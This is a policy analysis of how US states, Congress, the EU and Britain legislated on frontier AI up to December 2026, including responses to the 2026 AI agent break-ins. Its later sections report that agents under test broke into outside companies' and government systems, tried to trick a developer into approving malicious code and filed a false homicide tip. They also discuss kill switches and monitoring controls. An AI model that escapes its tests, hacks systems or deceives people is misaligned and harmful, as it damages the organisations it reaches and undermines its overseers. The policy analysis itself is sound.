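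OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, supported both bills and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. By then the political climate had changed, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems over the summer. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing laws. His order raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, had included audits and a shutdown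 capability.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated much lower fines before signing it. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Sponsors of a federal bill have grouped it with California's and New York's as laws that Congress should take over.

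Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It is only indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk, but its history shows that pressure can weaken a state AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the act. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mostly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason he replaced it.

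### Attempts at preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can fight them one at a time or ask Congress to preempt them all, which means passing a national rule that displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can do this whenever it has the votes, because the US Constitution puts federal statutes above state ones.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The vote showed that almost no senators would defend this moratorium, which would have blocked state rules with no federal rules to replace them. It did not prove that senators wanted AI regulation, though people often read it that way.

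President Trump then tried to override some state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only duty is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied certain federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, as EPIC's director Alan Butler pointed out, but lawsuits and lost funding can lead a state to reconsider. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission also lacked the power to override state laws.

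In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA, a tech trade group, welcomed the attention to American leadership in AI. Its argument for a single rulebook is worth considering, because a company that sells the same model in every state might face fifty sets of definitions and deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

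State laws and bills on frontier AI vary less than their number suggests, because the same few figures recur from one proposal to the next. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft shared SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But it allowed fines of up to $1 million per day. In exchange, it would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

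Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, making the national standard the most that any state may demand of companies rather than a minimum that states may add to. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court.

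Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding their own requirements for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 and California's auditing laws deal with these subjects. States could still protect minors, set terms for their own purchases and regulate companies that use AI.

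After the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of the House from January, Trahan proposed a further change in a summary dated 19 November 2026. It would convert Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She has not released the full text, and someone would have to decide what "more protective" means when, for example, a state requires faster reports than Congress does but about fewer kinds of incident. Industry might gain little from a floor, because the differences between states that it complains about could remain.

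### A Republican bill in Utah

The dispute over preemption does not divide neatly by party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives who had worked in technology sales at Google, proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. The bill used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably use it. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

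A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then failed in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it. The administration probably did help, but its influence is hard to separate from the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill, since Utah's legislature sits for 45 days a year and only about three weeks remained. The letter had no legal force, but senators knew that the executive order threatened some of their state's broadband money.

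On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he won the seat in November. The result shows that a Republican could defy a Republican White House on AI safety and still win a primary comfortably, but voters may have chosen him for other reasons. He had also written a popular kind of law, which lets people move their data from one social media service to another, and McCay may have had weaknesses of his own. One race is little evidence, and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, lost his race for Congress the same year after an industry-funded group spent heavily against him.

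Fiefia has continued to resist preemption. He signed the letter from the 203 state lawmakers, and he and a Democrat from Vermont lead a national task force on state AI policy. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as originally written, would have barred the core of HB 286.

### Veto points

A veto point is a stage at which one person or a minority can stop a law. A bill in Congress faces several. A committee chair can decline to hold a vote on it, and most bills fail this way. In the Senate, ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president with the support of 34 senators can stop almost any bill.

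These stages favour a bill's opponents, who can stop it at any one of them. As a purely illustrative example, a bill might have a 70% chance of getting through each of five stages (a committee and a full vote in each house, then the president's signature). If the stages were independent, its chance of passing all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In practice they are not independent, since a popular bill or a united party improves the odds at every stage. But a company with a limited lobbying budget can still concentrate it on the stage where the bill is weakest, which was the governor's decision in California in 2024 and the Senate in Utah.

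Alexander Hamilton conceded in *The Federalist* No. 73 (1788) that a veto would sometimes defeat good laws, but he thought that preventing bad ones would more than make up for this. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws supports his view. Its sponsors put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House had already passed it, and if that had been enough, no state could have enforced most AI laws until 2035. Even SB 1047's supporters might admit that a hasty law could use the wrong measure of danger. Training is becoming more efficient, so a threshold of 10^26 operations may eventually miss models that can do great harm.

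Hamilton's argument is strongest when doing nothing is tolerable. If AI systems grow more dangerous each year, the public faces a larger risk after a law is blocked than it did when the debate began, and Hamilton's comparison leaves out this harm from delay. How much weight to give his argument therefore depends on how fast one expects the danger to grow, and the two sides in the wider dispute already disagree about that.

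State laws change what happens when Congress does nothing. Before California acted, deadlock in Congress meant no rules for frontier AI, which suited opponents of regulation. Once SB 53 was in force, deadlock left California's rules in place. Opponents must now get a preemption bill through every legislative stage at which they could once block regulation, while supporters of the rules need to stop it at only one. This helps explain why the administration turned to lawsuits, funding conditions and letters. Supporters of a strict national law still face a possible veto from Trump, who has favoured a voluntary accord with the companies.

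### States as testing grounds

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. SB 53 partly fits this description. It gave legislators in Utah and drafters in Congress a working text to borrow from, and they could see that frontier companies had not left California because of it. New York's experience may eventually show whether its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours is practical.

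Federalism also lets one state accomplish a good deal. A safety framework published for California can be read anywhere, and a company is unlikely to build a less careful version of the same model for Nevada. This helps people who want regulation, but it means that California's legislators partly decide AI rules for Americans who cannot vote them out. Newsom and Anthropic have both said that national rules would be better. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic said it supported a state law anyway because AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington".

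The rest of Brandeis's comparison of states to laboratories fits AI less well. A badly set minimum wage mainly harms the state that set it, but a dangerous model released under one state's lax rules could harm people in every state. Experiments also need comparable results. If no catastrophe occurs, nobody will know whether California's law, New York's or neither was responsible, so the evidence will have to come from smaller incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on these from January 2027, but the reports will combine incidents and won't name the companies.

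## How the European Union legislated and Britain did not

Veto points explain much of Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI law, so other democracies are a better test of whether legislation itself is too slow for AI. The European Union has a law that covers frontier models, but it took more than five years to go from proposal to enforceable rules. Britain's government promised a narrower law in 2024 and has not introduced it, though a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass a bill far more easily than an American president can.

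### The AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and putting strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem, screen an applicant or help with a cyberattack, and its developer may not know how people will use it.

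An EU law needs the agreement of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, where national governments sit. The Council was already working on general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act went further and put duties on the developers of the underlying models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with voluntary codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The political agreement reached that December kept binding duties.

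Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. All these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027, and the Commission could not enforce any of the duties until 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from independent scientists until it could enforce the duties.

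Legislators noticed that the technology had changed and rewrote the bill late in the process to cover general-purpose models, which is some evidence against the objection that legislatures are too slow. They were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the bill could still be changed. If it had appeared two years later, they would have had to start an amending law.

### What the Omnibus postponed

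The duties on high-risk uses did not take effect on time. Companies wanted technical standards to follow, because regulators presume that a company following an official European standard complies with the Act, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell behind in writing them, and by November 2025 had announced exceptional measures to speed up, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. In September, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had opposed any delay, but the Commission proposed one on 19 November in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

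Negotiations on the Omnibus broke down once, over machinery and medical devices, before a deal on 7 May 2026. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new start dates for those duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026) reports that it strengthened the Commission's powers over these models. The delay therefore hardly affected the part of the Act that bears on catastrophic risk.

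The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate faster than it did with the original Act. It went from proposal to law in about eight months, compared with 39 for the Act. It added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, less than seven months after the deal. But the Omnibus amended an existing law, and much of industry wanted the delay. A new restriction that companies opposed would probably take longer.

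### Thirty-two months of AI progress

About 32 months passed between the political agreement and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. One measure of how much AI changed in that time comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each put the recent doubling time at about four months.

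If the length of the tasks that models can manage doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over 32 months, it grows about 24-fold (2^(32/7)) if it doubles every seven months and 256-fold (2^(32/4)) if it doubles every four. If a model could manage five-minute tasks at the start, its successor would be able to manage two-hour tasks at the slower rate and 21-hour tasks at the faster one.

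| Stage | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement to entry into force (August 2024) | 8 | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| Entry into force to duties on new models (August 2025) | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Duties to enforcement powers (August 2026) | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Whole period | 32 | 24-fold | 256-fold |

Final votes, legal checks and translation took up only the first eight months. The negotiators wrote the other 24 months into the Act as grace periods. Companies and the Commission needed some of that time to prepare, but legislators could have chosen a shorter wait. Most of the growth in the table therefore reflects a decision to go slowly.

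A 24-fold increase in the length of tasks does not mean a 24-fold increase in danger. METR's measure leaves out how a model behaves when unsupervised, how well its safeguards work and who can use it. A model that gives a would-be terrorist one good answer about a pathogen may be dangerous even if it cannot work alone for ten minutes. The measure is also based on tasks that models complete half the time, which is a low success rate for many purposes, although an attacker who can try repeatedly may not mind. It is most informative about dangers that require many steps without human help, such as breaking into a network or doing AI research. AI models that do AI research could also speed up AI progress. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of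 the work.

How quickly a law becomes outdated also depends on how legislators write it. A duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks" applies to a model with a 20-hour horizon as much as to one with a five-minute horizon. A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated sooner, and so does an assumption about where the danger will arise, such as the one the AI Act turned out to contain.

### The Commission's first four months

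Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, which means much of this first activity concerned copyright.

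The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models escaping control. On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

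The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. By then the Commission had held its powers for four months without fining a developer of general-purpose models or taking a model off the market.

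Part of the difficulty is legal, because the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argued that the rules therefore leave Europeans unprotected during that phase. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the Commission replied that it could act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. The Act partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that stem from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission's case is probably weaker for a model that a company has never released. Legislators wrote much of the Act as a product law, and a faster procedure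 would not have changed that.

The AI Office is also small, with around 125 employees. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The EU waited months to test Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, after American export control orders. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. More staff would help with the checking, but would not give the EU control over American export rules.

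### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it repeated the promise in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government did not list a frontier AI bill in its AI policy update of 7 September 2026. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. That would be much broader than the bill Labour had promised and would probably take longer to draft.

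The British Parliament can legislate quickly when a government with a large majority wants a law. In April 2025 it took a single day to pass a law letting ministers take control of a steelworks whose owner was about to shut down its furnaces. Slow procedure therefore cannot explain why there was no AI bill. The government had reasons to hesitate on AI, including its hopes for investment and its relations with Washington. People who think democracies will fail to control AI can still cite Britain as an example, but it is an example of a government choosing not to act rather than being unable to.

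ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has tried to change that choice by talking to politicians one at a time. One of its staff, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and found that few had kept up with AI or its risks. By December 2025 more than 100 politicians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They came from several parties and included MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. This suggests that some of the ignorance critics complain of in legislators can be cured with modest effort. The campaign has not produced a bill, because the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons and its backbenchers can seldom force a law on it.

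Britain has expertise. The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, without waiting for a law, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It also responded quickly when its own tests went wrong in late July 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes how agents misbehaved, including an attempt to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and published a report on 4 August. But it depends on companies' cooperation for access to their models and cannot order them to change or withdraw one. The EU has those powers but has fewer people to use them.

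### Laws built for speed

Legislators can write a statute that lets others make later decisions without waiting for them. Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, argues that the US Congress should do this. She thinks its older habit of letting agencies interpret vague laws no longer works. She writes that industry had captured some of those agencies, and that the Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss most of their heads and told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. She wants Congress to set firm duties and deadlines itself and leave the technical detail to experts.

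Delegated standards are the most familiar way to do this. The legislature sets the aim and a technical body writes the requirements, which it can revise without a new law. Kornbluh cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly under which American security, health and scientific agencies would have six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. Europe's experience with CEN and CENELEC suggests that delegation may save no time. Delegation also makes a political decision less visible to voters, because a committee that sets the pass mark for a safety test partly decides how much risk of mass death is acceptable. Such committees are also vulnerable to capture. A legislature can keep some control by reserving the right to reject the result. For example, the Commission can update the AI Act's computing threshold by itself, but Parliament or the Council can block the change.

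Codes of practice involve companies more openly in writing the rules. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models in under a year, after consulting developers, academics and campaigners. It was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A code can be produced quickly because it doesn't have to pass a vote. But without a vote, companies help negotiate the rules they must follow and can threaten not to sign, while citizens cannot easily tell who conceded what. The AI Act reduced the companies' bargaining power somewhat by letting the Commission impose common rules if the code was not ready or not good enough.

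Emergency orders are even faster, since an official can stop a model before any dispute about it is settled. The FRONTIER Act would provide for them in the United States, and an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposes letting California order a dangerous model shut down. But an official who can shut down a company's main product overnight can also use that power to punish a company that has displeased the government. Ordinary procedure guards against this but takes longer. For instance, before the Commission fines a developer, the developer may see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing, under the rules reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A legislature can instead let an order take effect immediately but expire within weeks unless a court or the legislature extends it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020, which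 Parliament passed in under a week, had a two-year limit and required a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. Emergency powers don't help if the person who holds them does not want to use them. Kornbluh quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

Default rules are meant for that situation. The legislature sets a deadline for the regulator and specifies what happens if the regulator misses it. Kornbluh cites American hazardous waste law as a precedent. In 1984 Congress suspected that the Environmental Protection Agency would delay, so it set dates after which companies could not put untreated hazardous waste into landfills unless the agency had set treatment standards by then. Companies that might otherwise have lobbied for delay now needed the agency to finish. The last deadline was 8 May 1990, and the agency issued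 its standards that day. An AI law could similarly bar the release of models above a certain computing threshold until a regulator had published safety standards for them.

Companies usually benefit from delay. Such a rule reverses this only if the default is strict. If companies may release anything until the standards appear, they benefit from delay as before. The rule also weakens accountability, because a crude rule can take effect without anyone deciding at that moment that it is wise. The legislators who voted for it may have left office, and they and the regulator can blame each other. A hostile administration might deliberately miss the deadline to make the law unpopular. Legislators can also back down. The EU's high-risk duties had a fixed starting date too, but Parliament and the Council moved it when the standards were not ready.

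## How governments responded to the AI break-ins of 2026

Some people who doubt that legislatures will act on a forecast of catastrophe still expect them to act after a warning shot, an incident that alarms people but does limited harm. Several such incidents came to light between July and October 2026. By early December, governments had had nearly five months to respond to the first.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had reached four other services, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar intrusions by models under test. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that its models had made unexpected contact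 with American government websites but had not reached private information. An OpenAI agent had also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. In October, Anthropic disclosed, among other incidents, that one of its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

### The record to December 2026

The table sorts the main responses by legal force. A binding measure creates a legal duty, an investigative one gathers information, and a voluntary one leaves the parties free to ignore it.

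| Date | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | A Senate subcommittee sends OpenAI 16 questions | Investigative |
| September | Twenty governments and the EU adopt a call for control of frontier models | Voluntary |
| 18 September | California's governor orders faster work on the state's AI rules | Binding on state officials |
| 23 September | Two members of Congress introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would be binding; not passed |
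| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue and incident channel with China | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry, and sends subpoenas in October | Investigative |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to assess AI's risks and opportunities | Investigative |
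| 16 October | Three US agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |
| By November | Virginia's governor orders a state plan for AI-related cyberattacks | Binding on state officials |
| 6 November | The European Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | Investigative |
| By December | An Australian parliamentary hearing examines the intrusion there | Investigative |

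The binding measures in the table apply to state officials, and California's new auditing laws apply to auditors. None of the responses set a new legal limit on what a company may train or release. The European Commission already had the power to restrict a model, but had not used it.

Some of these measures would probably have come without the break-ins. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that the FTC was already concerned before the recent incidents, which made the matter more urgent. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of their federal bill in June. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that China issued the third version of its AI safety framework in September, but it had issued the first two in September 2024 and September 2025. In Congress, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who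 had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, may have mattered as much as any incident. He left Anthropic in early September, warning publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a report that his resignation largely prompted three senior senators to negotiate a safety bill.

### What the inquiries could compel

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In his letter of 9 September, he called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless" and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

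A letter from a senator is only a request unless a committee backs it with a subpoena. House members had already asked OpenAI to provide incident logs by 24 August, and the company supplied only some of them, a week late. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) cites this delay and describes the Senate inquiry as a "mild concession" to public opposition. Committees may press harder from January, when the Democrats take control of both houses and gain the power to subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members have promised. Many concern chip exports, surveillance or children, and will compete with the break-ins for committees' time.

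The FTC could compel answers sooner. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in mid-October the agency subpoenaed documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its investigations can end in civil penalties. But the FTC enforces consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices and was not designed for judging whether a model is safe to build. A company that described its risks honestly might have little to fear from a deception case, however large the risks were. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in early September that there were already plenty of laws to govern AI, and an FTC official later told the *New York Post* that the agency was not telling companies to stop.

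State prosecutors also relied on consumer law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October and Texas followed on 23 October, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). They accused the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, which has little to do with agents escaping from tests. Florida went further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, a kind of limit that Congress had not imposed.

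### The White House accord and other promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems.
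- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

As written, the accord asks for more than SB 53, which requires no outside audit. But SB 53 is a law, and no one can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no single method of testing, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different audits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

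The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC has long treated breaking a public promise about privacy as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same argument against a company that advertised audits it never commissioned. The signatories also accepted that legislators might eventually write the measures into law. Either step would depend on officials who have so far preferred self-regulation.

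On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued further advice in the form of ten practices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that these urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Trump's new task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, promised its assessment within 120 days, or by about the start of February. On 9 October it called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, but did not require them to.

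The most important new promise abroad was the dialogue between the United States and China. In August, Fortune (2026) noted that Trump's administration was planning a September summit with Xi Jinping on AI risk. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither government promised to restrain any company. The channel could still matter for American law, because fear of losing to China was one of the main reasons Republican leaders gave for leaving companies alone.

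### Why Congress passed no law before the election

Congress had little time. On 21 July, just after the first break-in became public, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, 2026). By mid-September, the House had one working week left before the election (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The lack of time explains part of the failure, but congressional leaders choose how to use the days they have, and in 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 11 September attacks.

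In 2026 the leaders who set Congress's schedule did not want an AI law badly enough to make time for one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, as saying of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". He added that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the public alarm. Because Trump could veto a bill, members who might have accepted one had less reason to spend a scarce week on it.

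Supporters of regulation also disagreed about what to pass. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors in both parties, but some Democrats and safety advocates disliked that it would preempt state laws. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to run a testing programme. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people who knew of the talks saw this bill as the only realistic chance of a safety law before the election. Five days later the senators had still not released it, and Thune was unsure whether it would gain support.

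On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but can be blocked by a single objection. The bill would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models and left the companies in control of it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Republicans blocked two such attempts that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably in the session after it too.

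Washington seems to have been able to move faster on AI when the issue was China. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed a former executive at a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia was a Chinese intelligence asset. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties also backed adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Officials may have been drafting the rule before the scandal, and the government already had the power to restrict exports without creating a new agency. Even so, the contrast is hard to reconcile with the view that the federal government is simply too slow. Political support seems to explain it better than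 a shortage of working days, since limits on China had bipartisan support, unlike limits on American companies.

### Whether legislators know enough

Paul said he objected because Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy replied that another study would mean more delay.

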